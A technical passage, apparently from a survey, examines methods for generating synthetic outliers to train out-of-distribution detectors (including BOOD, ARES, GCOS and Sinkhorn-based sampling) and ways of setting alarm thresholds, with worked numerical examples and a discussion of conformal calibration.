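A second difficulty for any method that defines the outlier region by low density is that density depends on the choice of coordinates, as Amram and colleagues' $\sqrt{y}$ example illustrated. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this dependence undermines detection even when the density model is exact.

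In one dimension, if codes $z$ have density $p(z)$ and an increasing function converts each $z$ to $w$, the density of $w$ is

$$p_w(w) = \frac{p(z)}{dw/dz}$$

Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density. If a change of coordinates $w(z)$ has slope $dw/dz = p(z)^2$ at each point, the new density is $1/p(z)$, which is high wherever the original density $p(z)$ was low. For a standard Gaussian, the density is 0.40 at $z = 0$ and 0.054 at $z = 2$. In the new coordinates these become 2.5 and 18.5, so the centre of the data is now the least dense point.

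This change loses no information, because a decoder can convert $w$ back to $z$ and produce exactly the same images. Both sets of coordinates therefore give the same reconstruction error. The VAE's penalty restricts the choice of coordinates, but a plain autoencoder has no such penalty, so two equally good autoencoders could place the low-density region around different images. Neighbour distances also depend on the coordinates, because stretching one coordinate can change which candidate is furthest from the data.

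Comparisons between classes are more robust. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true densities of two classes, a change of coordinates divides both by the same slope, so the ratio $p_A/p_B$ stays the same. A check that rejects a candidate because another class makes it more likely would therefore give the same answer in any coordinates. The sampling threshold, which sets how low the density must be, can give different answers in different coordinates.

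### Testing the decoded samples

When an outlier has a decoder, one can test the image instead of the code. One test decodes a candidate $\tilde z$ into an image and encodes that image again:

$$z' = e\big(d(\tilde z)\big)$$

If $z'$ lies among the training codes, the candidate probably decoded to something ordinary, and the method can discard it. In the sigmoid example, codes of 4 and 8 decode to almost the same image, so the encoder will probably return similar codes for both images.

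This test depends on the encoder, which can map an unfamiliar image into the middle of the training codes and cause the test to discard a good outlier. Reconstruction error from the same autoencoder is no safer, since Bouman and Heskes found that an autoencoder can also reconstruct unfamiliar images well. A separately trained density model therefore provides a more independent check.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) uses density models to check whether generated images still belong to the training distribution. The images come from three programs that alter existing images to expose a classifier's mistakes, not from sampled latent codes.

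A VAE encoded each image, sampled a code from the resulting distribution and calculated the original image's probability under the decoder's output. An image counted as invalid if this probability fell below a threshold. Dola and colleagues set the threshold for digits at the value that best separated them from clothing images, which served as known invalid examples. They judged 42% of the generated images invalid on average. To collect outliers, a method could use the same test and keep only the images that fail it.

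When the test was repeated with PixelCNN++, both it and the VAE marked every image from one of the programs as invalid. Their results differed sharply for another program, DLFuzz, which makes small changes to real images. For three of the four digit classifiers, the VAE marked 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's images as invalid, and for the fourth less than 1%. PixelCNN++ marked all of them as invalid. On house numbers, the VAE marked 9% to 20% of DLFuzz's images as invalid, and PixelCNN++ marked more than 60%.

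Both models had separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, with an F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall) of 0.99. Doing well on far-OOD images therefore did not ensure that the models agreed on images near the edge of the data, where most synthetic outliers are meant to lie. Dola and colleagues limited their tests to digits and house numbers to avoid the likelihood failure seen in models trained on CIFAR-10.

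People can judge decoded images more directly. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) sampled codes at random from a VAE's Gaussian prior and decoded them into images of digits and clothing. They wanted to find realistic images that a classifier gets wrong, so they collected 1,000 images of each kind on which the classifier disagreed with the intended label. Human reviewers then discarded 337 of the digit images and 313 of the clothing images because they looked out-of-distribution or did not match their label.

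These codes came from the region that the training data should occupy, so a central code does not guarantee an ordinary image, just as a remote code does not guarantee an outlier. However, the discard rate of about a third applies only to images that the classifier got wrong. Byun and colleagues had to generate about 300,000 digits to find 1,000 such images, and most of the others may have been ordinary. Reviewing took about two seconds per image, so one person could check 10,000 synthetic outliers in five or six hours.

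Human review is less useful when the decoder is poor. The same group's VAE produced CIFAR-10 images so blurry that the objects were not always recognisable, even when it reconstructed real photographs. A reviewer or a density model might reject all such images, wherever their codes lay, and a detector trained on them could learn to recognise blur instead of the edge of the data. Decoding some ordinary training codes provides a control. If the reviewer or density model rejects those images too, the decoder is at fault, and the test cannot show whether the outlier region is separate from the data.

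## How far from the training data the artificial outliers should lie

Artificial outliers should lie far enough from the training data that the detector rejects few ordinary inputs, but close enough that it still rejects unfamiliar ones. Suppose the training codes follow a standard Gaussian in one dimension, and a detector learns to separate them from an equal number of outliers drawn from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and the same variance. The best boundary is halfway, at $m/2$. With $m = 2$, the boundary is at 1 and the detector rejects 16% of ordinary inputs. With $m = 6$, it is at 3 and the detector rejects about 0.1%. With $m = 20$, it is at 10, so the detector accepts an unfamiliar input at 6 as normal.

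FPR95 and AUROC depend only on how the detector ranks inputs, not on where its own boundary falls, so they do not measure this effect directly. In the example, the score rises steadily from left to right for every value of $m$, so both metrics are the same in all three cases. The outliers' distance from the training data affects these metrics only if it changes the shape of the learned boundary or the features.

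Researchers have proposed placing outliers just past a boundary, as far away as possible, or over a range of distances.

### Just past the boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, place their outliers just across a boundary because they expect images near it to be the most informative for refining it. They mean the classifier's decision boundary between two known classes, which is different from the outer edge of the data. The method uses the same kind of text-linked feature space and image decoder as Dream-OOD, but finds its outliers differently:

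1. Move each training feature $z$ in small steps that raise the classifier's loss $\ell$ for the correct class $y$, and count the steps until the predicted class changes:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\,\ell(f(z), y)\big)$$

2. Select the features that needed the fewest steps.
3. Move these features across the boundary in the same way, then continue for $c$ more steps.
4. Decode the results into images, and train the detector to reject them.

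In the two-cloud example, the decision boundary is the vertical axis. With a step size of 0.1, the code $(0.45, 0)$ from the right-hand class crosses it on the fifth step, at $(-0.05, 0)$. Two more steps take it to $(-0.25, 0)$, where the density of training codes is still about 30% of the density at a cloud's centre. Twenty more steps instead of two would take it to $(-2.05, 0)$, very near the centre of the other class. The method therefore needs a real gap between the classes and a value of $c$ that makes the steps end inside that gap. It also places no outliers on the outer sides of the data, near points such as $(5.4, 0)$.

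The table compares average FPR95 over five OOD datasets for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 74.0% | 49.0% |
| NPOS | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 38.8% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 35.4% |

The comparison with Dream-OOD is the most informative because the two methods share much of their design. On CIFAR-100, moving the outliers to the decision boundary coincided with a fall of almost 30 percentage points in the average false positive rate. The largest improvements were on house numbers, from 58.8% to 5.4%, and textures, from 46.6% to 5.1%. Neither resembles anything in CIFAR-100, so outliers placed between known classes can also help with far-OOD inputs. On ImageNet-100, however, the average improved by only 3.4 points, and one scene dataset became slightly harder to detect.

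### As far away as possible

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, object that outliers made from training data stay near its edge and so lack the characteristics of real outliers. They aim to sample as far from the training region as possible. Distance has another possible advantage, since a point far from all the training data is less likely to be an ordinary input with the wrong label. Their method has four stages:

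1. **Escape.** Blend each training image $x$ with an image of a fractal, a repeating geometric pattern: $x^* = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{fractal}}$. The blend keeps the class label of $x$.
2. **Expansion.** Pass the blends through the classifier, and mix the features of random pairs in the same way.
3. **Estimation.** Fit one Gaussian to all the mixed features, regardless of class, and sample outliers from where its density is lowest.
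4. **Divergence.** Train the network to separate the energies of the outliers from those of the blends, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.

Each mixture made in the expansion stage lies on the line between two features, so it can fill the gap between two classes but cannot go beyond the outermost features. Mixing also reduces the variance, by a third if $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1, which makes a Gaussian fitted to the mixed features about 18% narrower in every direction. Without the fractals, outliers drawn from its tail would lie closer to the data than outliers drawn in the same way from the unmixed features, so any gain in distance has to come from the escape stage.

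The last stage also trains the detector with the blended images as in-distribution examples. The outliers may be far from the original photographs, but the detector learns to separate them from images that have already moved in the same direction. Jung and colleagues report better detection across a broad range of settings. This improvement is weak evidence for placing outliers far away, because ARES differs from VOS in its in-distribution examples, density model and loss, as well as in the distance of its outliers.

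### Over a range of distances

LS-VOS (2023) creates outliers by adding noise of varying strength to the training codes in an autoencoder's latent space. Stronger noise places the outliers farther from the data, so the detector trains on both near and distant ones.

The effect of a given noise level depends on how many dimensions the latent space has. Suppose the codes follow a standard Gaussian and the noise has the same spread. In two dimensions, only 22% of the noisy codes land outside the radius that holds 95% of the training codes. In eight dimensions 46% do, and in 64 dimensions about 98% do. A noise level that produces mostly mislabelled ordinary codes in a small latent space can therefore produce almost none in a large one. Varying the noise level makes it more likely that some outliers will lie at a useful distance, but the weakest noise will still put outliers among the data unless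 they are filtered out.

### A shell between two percentiles

The distance can also come from the data. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, sample outliers from a shell that begins near the edge of the data and ends a little further out. Their reasoning is that outliers too close to real features are impossible to separate from them, while very distant ones are too easy to improve the detector. Their method, GCOS, works in a classifier's feature space and scores a point $z$ by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean $\mu$:

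$$S(z) = \sum_{i} \frac{\big((z-\mu)^\top v_i\big)^2}{\lambda_i + \epsilon}$$

where $v_i$ are the principal directions of the class's features, $\lambda_i$ are the variances along them, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method then works as follows:

1. At the start of each pass through the training data, compute the scores of held-out images from each class, and record the 95th and 99th percentiles, $q_{95}$ and $q_{99}$.
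2. Find the principal directions of recent training features. Set aside the leading ones that together account for 90% of the variance, and keep the low-variance directions that remain.
3. Choose one of these directions $v$, or the average of several, and find the distances $\alpha$ at which $S(\mu + \alpha v)$ reaches $q_{95}$ and $q_{99}$.
4. Draw $\alpha$ uniformly between the two distances, and place the outlier at $\mu + \alpha v$ or $\mu - \alpha v$.

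As in MaRS, low-variance directions are useful because even a small step along them is unusual.

Step 3 uses a binary search, which works because the score rises as a point moves away from the mean. The search starts with a range known to contain the correct distance, tests the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain that distance, and repeats. If the range is 0 to 10 and the correct distance is 2.45, the first three midpoints are 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The first two are too far and the third is too near, so the correct distance lies between 1.25 and 2.5. Fifteen halvings narrow a range of 10 to about 0.0003.

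For Gaussian data, the chi-square distribution gives the shell without any search. The last column shows roughly where the least likely of 10,000 samples lies, which is the sample VOS would keep.

| Dimensions | Inner radius (95%) | Outer radius (99%) | Width of shell | Least likely of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 | 3.03 | 0.59 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 3.94 | 4.48 | 0.54 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 9.15 | 9.65 | 0.51 | 10.7 |

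All radii are in standard deviations. The GCOS shell, like the shell that holds most Gaussian codes, stays nearly the same width as its radius grows with the number of dimensions. Its width therefore falls from 24% of the inner radius in two dimensions to 6% in 64. The VOS outlier lies outside the whole GCOS shell in every case, so GCOS is the more conservative method by Mahalanobis distance.

By construction, about 4% of real codes also have scores inside the shell, but in high dimensions they can still be separate from the outliers. A real code in 64 dimensions reaches a distance of 9.15 by being slightly unusual in many directions, while a GCOS outlier that uses a single direction must be more than nine standard deviations out in that direction and exactly average in all the others. For a Gaussian, the probability of a value that extreme in a given direction is below one in a billion billion.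 In two dimensions, however, 1.4% of real codes are more than 2.45 standard deviations from the mean in a given direction.

An outlier can therefore lie just past the 95% boundary by Mahalanobis distance and still be easy to recognise. Averaging several directions spreads the deviation across them. If a distance of 9.15 is split evenly across 64 directions with equal variance, the outlier deviates by only 1.14 standard deviations along each. This may explain why Karzanov and Detyniecki found that averaging more directions consistently raised AUROC and lowered FPR95, although the greater variety of outliers could also be responsible.

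In a two-dimensional plot of the learned features, GCOS outliers lay mostly on the outer sides of neighbouring classes, while VOS outliers surrounded each class and also filled the area between classes. Unlike GCOS, BOOD places its outliers between classes and leaves the outer sides empty.

### How well the shell works

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS mainly on near-OOD data. In one task, every digit has a fixed colour and the outliers are the same digits in other colours. The other outliers are unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial objects from MVTec, and retinal images showing diseases other than the one in the training data. The comparison includes NCIS, which Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila introduced in 2024. NCIS extends Dream-OOD by using a normalizing flow to model the curved region that each class occupies, then sampling outliers based on that shape. The table gives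 AUROC.

| Method | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | MVTec | Retinal images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic outliers | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% | 84.6% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% | 85.8% |
| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 92.0% |
| GCOS | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 93.5% |

GCOS had the highest average and came first on every task except MVTec, where its FPR95 was 23.1%, compared with 3.1% for NCIS. Training without synthetic outliers gave 27.7% and VOS gave 70.8%, so the VOS outliers made detection worse on this task.

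MVTec may be a poor test of where outliers should lie, because it has only 1,319 training images for seven classes. The coloured digits provided about 600 held-out images per class. The same proportion of MVTec would be about 19 per class, and the 99th percentile of 19 scores is close to the highest score. All of the FPR95 figures above are also whole multiples of 1/65, which suggests that they were calculated from only 65 images. If so, the difference between GCOS and NCIS is 13 images.

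Repeated runs make GCOS's overall lead over NCIS less certain, and another set of runs could easily change their ranking. Over five random seeds, GCOS averaged an AUROC of 92.9% on the coloured digits, 97.4% on dog breeds, 98.7% on MVTec and 76.6% on retinal images. The mean of these is 91.4%, slightly below NCIS's 92.0% in the main comparison. No repeated runs are reported for NCIS. GCOS's FPR95 on MVTec averaged 3.1%, matching NCIS, but on the coloured digits it rose from 1.0% to 23.5%.

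GCOS also differs from VOS in its loss, which requires the scores of real features and outliers to differ by a margin. The margin is adjusted to the spread of the real scores in each batch. Karzanov and Detyniecki also tested GCOS outliers with the VOS loss, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The CIFAR rows are averages over four OOD datasets.

| In-distribution data | Gaussian outliers, VOS loss | GCOS outliers, VOS loss | GCOS outliers, margin loss |
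|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| Coloured digits | 94.7% | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Dog breeds | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Retinal images | 70.5% | 80.1% | 79.2% |

The first two columns differ only in the outliers. The new outliers raised AUROC by almost ten points on retinal images, made little difference on dog breeds and CIFAR-100, and lowered it on CIFAR-10 and the coloured digits. The improvement on the coloured digits therefore came entirely from the change of loss. In object detection with PASCAL VOC as the in-distribution data, the full method did worse than VOS. Its FPR95 was 51.3% on MS-COCO and 60.7% on OpenImages, compared with 47.5% and 51.3% for VOS.

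Even the first two columns do not isolate the effect of distance, because GCOS changes the directions as well as the radius. Karzanov and Detyniecki varied the number of directions and the share of variance used to choose them but kept the 95th and 99th percentiles fixed, so their results cannot show whether this shell is better than one closer in or further out.

### Sinkhorn outlier generation

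Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, combine a minimum distance from the training data with a limit on how far an outlier may drift from its class. They measure distance with an energy taken from Sinkhorn optimal transport, a smoothed way of calculating the cost of moving one distribution onto another. For a latent point $z$ and training codes $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the energy is

$$E(z) = -\varepsilon\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(z,\,z_i)/\varepsilon}\Big)$$

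where $d$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ controls the smoothing. It is different from the classifier's free energy that VOS uses. Sun and Liu show that it equals the lowest possible value of

$$\sum_i w_i\, d(z, z_i) + \varepsilon\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)$$

over all sets of weights $w_i$ that add up to one. The first sum favours putting all the weight on the nearest training code, and the second favours spreading it evenly. Suppose there are two training codes, at distances 1 and 3 from $z$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the energy is 1.07, close to the distance to the nearest code. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 1.57, and with $\varepsilon = 10$ it is 1.95, close to the average distance of 2. The energy is thus a compromise between nearest-neighbour distance and mean distance.

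The method generates outliers as follows:

1. Compute the energy of every training code, and select those with the highest energies as anchors.
2. Draw many candidates around an anchor by adding Gaussian noise, for example 128 in the time-series tests.
3. Discard every candidate whose energy is below the sampling threshold $\tau_E$.
4. Discard every candidate whose cosine similarity to the vector representing its class is below a second threshold.
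5. Keep the remaining candidate with the highest energy. If the data are images, decode it with a diffusion model.

Sun and Liu distinguish their energy from a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on each training code, but they acknowledge that the two rank points identically when $d$ is squared Euclidean distance. Their experiments use cosine distance between vectors of length 1, which is half the squared Euclidean distance. The energy therefore ranks points in the same way as a Gaussian density estimate with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on the same training codes. Any advantage over their density-based alternative probably comes from the amount of smoothing or the choice of training codes, not from a different criterion for outliers.

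### Varying the sampling threshold

Sun and Liu used an existing anomaly detector, CARLA, and replaced only its method of generating outliers. They varied the sampling threshold on five time-series benchmarks while keeping the same trained encoder. The table gives the average F1 (which combines precision and recall), the average amount by which accepted outliers exceeded the threshold, and the share of anchors that yielded at least one acceptable candidate.

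| Threshold level | Average F1 | Energy above threshold | Anchors with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.387 | 0.225 | 100% |
| 0.70 | 0.409 | 0.224 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.430 | 0.217 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.432 | 0.126 | 100% |
| 0.98 | 0.422 | 0.109 | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.384 | 0.079 | 94.5% |

The levels are probably percentiles of the energies of the training codes. Sun and Liu do not say this where they report the results, but their appendix sets the default threshold at the 95th percentile plus a margin of 0.04, and the results at 0.95 match those of the default method. If so, a level of 0.50 allows any outlier less typical than half of the training data, while 0.99 requires outliers to be less typical than almost all of it.

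Performance was nearly flat for thresholds from 0.90 to 0.98 and fell on both sides, which is good evidence against a very low threshold. However, the rise in F1 from 0.387 to 0.430 across thresholds of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 is hard to explain. The method keeps the candidate with the highest energy, so raising the threshold should change nothing while that candidate still passes. Every anchor had an acceptable candidate at all three thresholds, so something else must have changed. Sun and Liu say the threshold also affects the choice of anchors, which could explain the rise, but their algorithm selects a fixed number of anchors without using the threshold.

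The fall at 0.99 is also weak evidence that distant outliers are harmful. At that level, 5.5% of anchors produced no outliers, so parts of the boundary may have lost coverage. The noise around each anchor also stayed the same size, so even at the strictest setting, the outliers were fairly close to the data.

With the default threshold, the average F1 was 0.432, compared with 0.390 for outliers chosen by nearest-neighbour distance, 0.393 for those chosen by a density estimate, 0.340 for random ones and 0.362 for CARLA's own. Since everything else in CARLA stayed the same, the choice of outliers accounts for these differences. At thresholds of 0.50 and 0.99, the F1 was no better than with the nearest-neighbour and density methods, so the advantage depends on the threshold.

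Sun and Liu tested the placement more directly in a simulation. They generated data from three known random processes and used exact likelihoods to define a narrow band just outside the normal data. Their method placed 62.9% of its outliers in this band, compared with 30.5% for the density estimate, 29.8% for nearest neighbours and 22.9% for random outliers. A detector trained on its outliers was also the best at recognising new examples from the band. But placing outliers at the right distance does not ensure that they surround the data. The method's outliers covered only 23.6% of the band's regions on average, and coverage of the worst region was 1.2%.

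### The class constraint and the image results

The threshold sets a minimum distance, while the class constraint limits how far a candidate can move from its intended class. Sun and Liu found that on ImageNet-100 the constraint raised what they call purity, the share of candidates whose nearest training code belongs to the intended class, from 0.381 to 0.824. The constraint therefore reduces the risk, described in the previous section, that an outlier for one class will land inside another.

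Purity does not measure whether the candidates are outliers, since an exact copy of a training image would have perfect purity. The constraint also removes points midway between two classes if they are too far from the intended class vector, although a detector may need such points to learn to reject inputs that blend classes.

On ImageNet-100, Sinkhorn outlier generation had an average FPR95 of 15.3%, against 17.7% for the next best method, 33.9% for NCIS and 35.4% for BOOD. On CIFAR-100, BOOD had a lower average FPR95 than the Sinkhorn method, 10.7% against 12.4%, and a slightly higher AUROC. Most of the FPR95 difference came from photographs of places, on which BOOD scored 40.6% and the Sinkhorn method 47.5%. Sun and Liu took BOOD's figures from earlier publications because it had no official code, and they left it out of their formal ranking. The results on the two datasets give no consistent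 reason to prefer one method's distances to the other's.

### Which comparisons isolate distance

Most of the evidence for each answer comes from comparisons in which several things changed at once.

| Comparison | What changed besides distance |
|---|---|
| BOOD and Dream-OOD | The directions and the choice of starting features |
| ARES and VOS | The in-distribution examples, the density model and the loss |
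| Full GCOS and VOS | The directions and the loss |
| GCOS and VOS outliers with the same loss | The directions |
| Sinkhorn method and BOOD on images | The starting features, the directions and the class constraint |
| Sinkhorn threshold levels | Possibly the anchors, and coverage at the highest level |
| NPOS noise widths | Nothing by design, but wider noise also covers more directions |

The last two rows come closest to testing the effect of distance. Tao and colleagues found that moderate noise widths all worked in NPOS, but very wide noise made detection worse. In the Sinkhorn sweep, a broad range of settings near the edge of the data worked well. These results suggest that outliers should lie a little beyond the edge, but that the exact distance is not critical. They are also evidence against the claim that outliers should be as far away as possible, although neither experiment tested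 the outliers that ARES produces.

Differences in a network's features can affect results more than the choice of method for generating outliers. VOS had an average FPR95 of 49.0% on ImageNet-100 in the comparison by Liao and colleagues, and 28.4% in tests by Karzanov and Detyniecki on the same four OOD collections. Both groups used the same type of network, but Karzanov and Detyniecki started from one already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The two VOS results differ by about 20 points, while VOS and GCOS differed by only 0.8 points in Karzanov and Detyniecki's tests, where GCOS had an FPR95 of 27.6%. Comparisons between separate papers therefore provide little evidence about where outliers should lie.

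A decisive experiment would vary only the distance and fix the encoder, the starting points, the directions, the number of outliers and the loss. The encoder would have to be frozen because training it on outliers moves the features, which changes the distance being tested. Along each direction, the experiment could place outliers at the radii that hold 95%, 99% and 99.9% of held-out codes, then at two and three times the largest of these. The multiples matter in high dimensions, where the percentile radii lie close together. For standard Gaussian data in 64 dimensions, the 95% radius is 9.15 and the 99.9% radius is only about 10.2.

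The experiment would also need several random seeds and separate results for near-OOD and far-OOD data, because the best distance may differ between them. It should report how many ordinary inputs the detector rejects at its own learned boundary, which AUROC and FPR95 don't measure. The outliers used to choose the best distance should come from different datasets than those used to test it.

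## Where to set the threshold that raises an alarm

The sampling threshold is used only during training, where it determines which synthetic points count as outliers, while the alarm threshold determines which real inputs the finished detector flags. The two thresholds may apply to different scores. GCOS uses percentiles of Mahalanobis distance to set where synthetic outliers lie, but its finished detector scores inputs by energy. Even when both thresholds use the same score, training on the outliers changes the features, so the same cutoff can accept a different share of the data afterwards.

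A high AUROC does not determine the alarm threshold either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two detectors both give familiar inputs scores from 0.1 to 0.2, but one gives every outlier 0.9 and the other 0.21. Both have an AUROC of 100%, but with a threshold of 0.5 the first detector makes no errors and the second misses every outlier. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the usual metrics for ignoring this and propose one that penalises poor separation between the two sets of scores. Their metric favours detectors that still work well with a badly placed threshold, but someone still has to choose the threshold. FPR95 does fix a threshold, but the choice is arbitrary, as *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025)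 points out.

### Three rules for choosing the threshold

A chi-square cutoff assumes that the latent codes are Gaussian and sets the threshold at the radius that would contain, say, 95% of them. It needs no held-out data, but it fails if the codes have a different shape or spread. If they are Gaussian but spread 10% more widely in every direction than in the fitted model, the false-alarm rate rises from the intended 5% to 8% in two dimensions, 12% in eight and 31% in 64. The error grows with dimension because the codes concentrate in a thin shell close to the cutoff.

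The threshold can be set at a quantile of the scores of held-out in-distribution (ID) examples, such as the value that 95% of the scores fall below. The held-out examples must not have been used to build the detector, but their scores need not follow any particular distribution. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects robot failures, sets its threshold this way from normal runs and needs no examples of failure. However, this method ignores how outliers score, so the detector may miss most of them. The false-alarm rate will also differ from the intended rate if the held-out examples do not represent later inputs.

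A cutoff tuned on known outliers can balance false alarms against missed outliers, but only for outliers similar to the known ones. Suppose ID scores have mean 0 and known outliers have mean 6, both with variance 1. A cutoff of 3 gives a false alarm rate and a miss rate of about 0.1% each. If the outliers in deployment have mean 2 instead, this cutoff detects only 16% of them, while a cutoff at the 95% quantile of the ID scores, 1.64, would detect 64%. Dola and colleagues' density models had a similar problem with images near the edge of the data.

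Known outliers can still support a formal guarantee. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests candidate thresholds on recorded successes and failures of robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It accepts a threshold only if statistical tests support that the threshold meets targets for both false alarms and missed failures, and it sets no threshold if none passes. The guarantee covers runs like the recorded ones, not new kinds of failure.

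### Why scores from the fitting data set the threshold too low

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error on the training examples. New examples from the same distribution therefore tend to have larger errors, and more than 5% of these errors will exceed the 95th percentile of the training errors.

The same problem affects latent distance, even if the encoder is frozen. Suppose the codes are Gaussian in 64 dimensions and we estimate their mean and covariance from 200 examples. The average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 64 for those examples but about 96 for new ones, because the estimated covariance fits random variation in the 200. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the 200 examples' distances would flag about 78% of new familiar inputs. With 5,000 examples, it would flag about 6%.

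Common software sets thresholds from the training data. DataEval, a Python library for checking datasets, has an autoencoder detector with a setting for the percentage of training data to treat as normal. Its documentation gives a default of 100, which puts the threshold at the largest training error, so a single corrupted image could determine the threshold. DataEval's tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution samples* uses 95 instead. It trains detectors on images of the digits 0 to 7, then tests them on 1,000 new images of those digits and 1,000 images of the digits 8 and 9.

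| Detector | Familiar digits flagged | Unseen digits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 7.3% | 27.4% |
| VAE, reconstruction error | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Autoencoder with latent density | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| VAE with latent density | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 4.2% | 21.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 4.8% | 37.0% |

The nearest-neighbour detectors use a small classifier's outputs, and the others use an autoencoder. With 1,000 test images, chance typically moves a 5% false-alarm rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so only the plain autoencoder's rate is clearly above 5%. The VAE's rate was nearly correct, but it flagged unseen digits less often than familiar ones, so a nearly correct false-alarm rate doesn't show that a detector can find outliers. The tutorial trained every network for only three passes through the data, so the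 results are not a fair ranking of the methods.

A threshold's actual false-alarm rate can be far above its target. In *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, Sánchez Andreu (2026) re-examined his own earlier detector of machine faults. He had set a Mahalanobis threshold at the 99.9th percentile of distances for the recordings used to fit the mean and covariance, and had described the result as a 0.1% false-alarm rate. On held-out normal recordings from three test runs, the actual rate ranged from 0.05% to 16.6% with one encoder and from 2.1% to 4.6% with another. Overfitting cannot fully explain these differences, because one rate was below the target. The machines may also have changed between recordings.

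Calibration data must also exclude examples used for tuning. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), which tests detectors of artificially generated chest X-rays, describes an audit of one detector's calibration data. The audit found 58 patients whose images had been used to fit the detector and 28 whose images had been used to tune it. Removing all 86 left 2,914 patients. For the same reason, Karzanov and Detyniecki use one held-out set to place synthetic outliers during training and another to calibrate the finished detector.

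### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns the held-out quantile into a threshold with a guaranteed average false-alarm rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents a version for outlier detection, which works with any score:

1. Fit the detector on the training data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Score $n$ held-out ID examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
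3. For a target false-alarm rate $a$, take as the threshold the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a)\rceil$$

4. Flag a new input if its score is above the threshold.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. A new ID score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places among the held-out scores, so it exceeds the $k$-th with probability $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which is at most $a$.

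With $n = 100$ and $a = 5\%$, the calculation gives 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96. The threshold is the 96th score, and the false-alarm probability is 5/101, or 4.95%. Using the 95th score would give 6/101, or 5.94%, which is above the 5% target.

One can also express the result as a p-value, the share of scores at least as high as the new one, counting the new score itself:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

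The detector flags an input if $p = (k+1)/(n+1)$ is at most $a$, the target false-alarm rate. Here $n$ is the number of held-out examples, and $k$ is how many of them score at least as high as the input. If four of 100 held-out examples do, $p$ is 4.95%, so a detector with a 5% target raises an alarm. The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so the detector can flag an input only if there are at least $1/a - 1$ held-out examples, which is 19 for a target of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

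### How much the false-alarm rate varies

The 4.95% is an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, and its 96th score may be low or high by chance. For continuous scores, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-k$ and $k$. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses this result to plan how much calibration data to collect. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the false-alarm rate for a 5% target.

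| Held-out examples | Rank used | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 4.95% | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 951 | 5.00% | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 9,501 | 5.00% | 0.2 points |

With the threshold at the 96th-lowest of 100 calibration scores, the false-alarm rate lies between 2.0% and 8.9% for nine calibration sets in ten, and it exceeds 5% for 44% of them. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the tail gives the chance of drawing a calibration set with an unusually high rate. Raising the threshold to the 99th score would lower the average rate to 2% and keep the rate at or below 5% for 96% of calibration sets, but the detector would miss more outliers.

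In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested whether false-alarm rates follow the Beta distribution, using more than 530,000 images of house numbers. They divided the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

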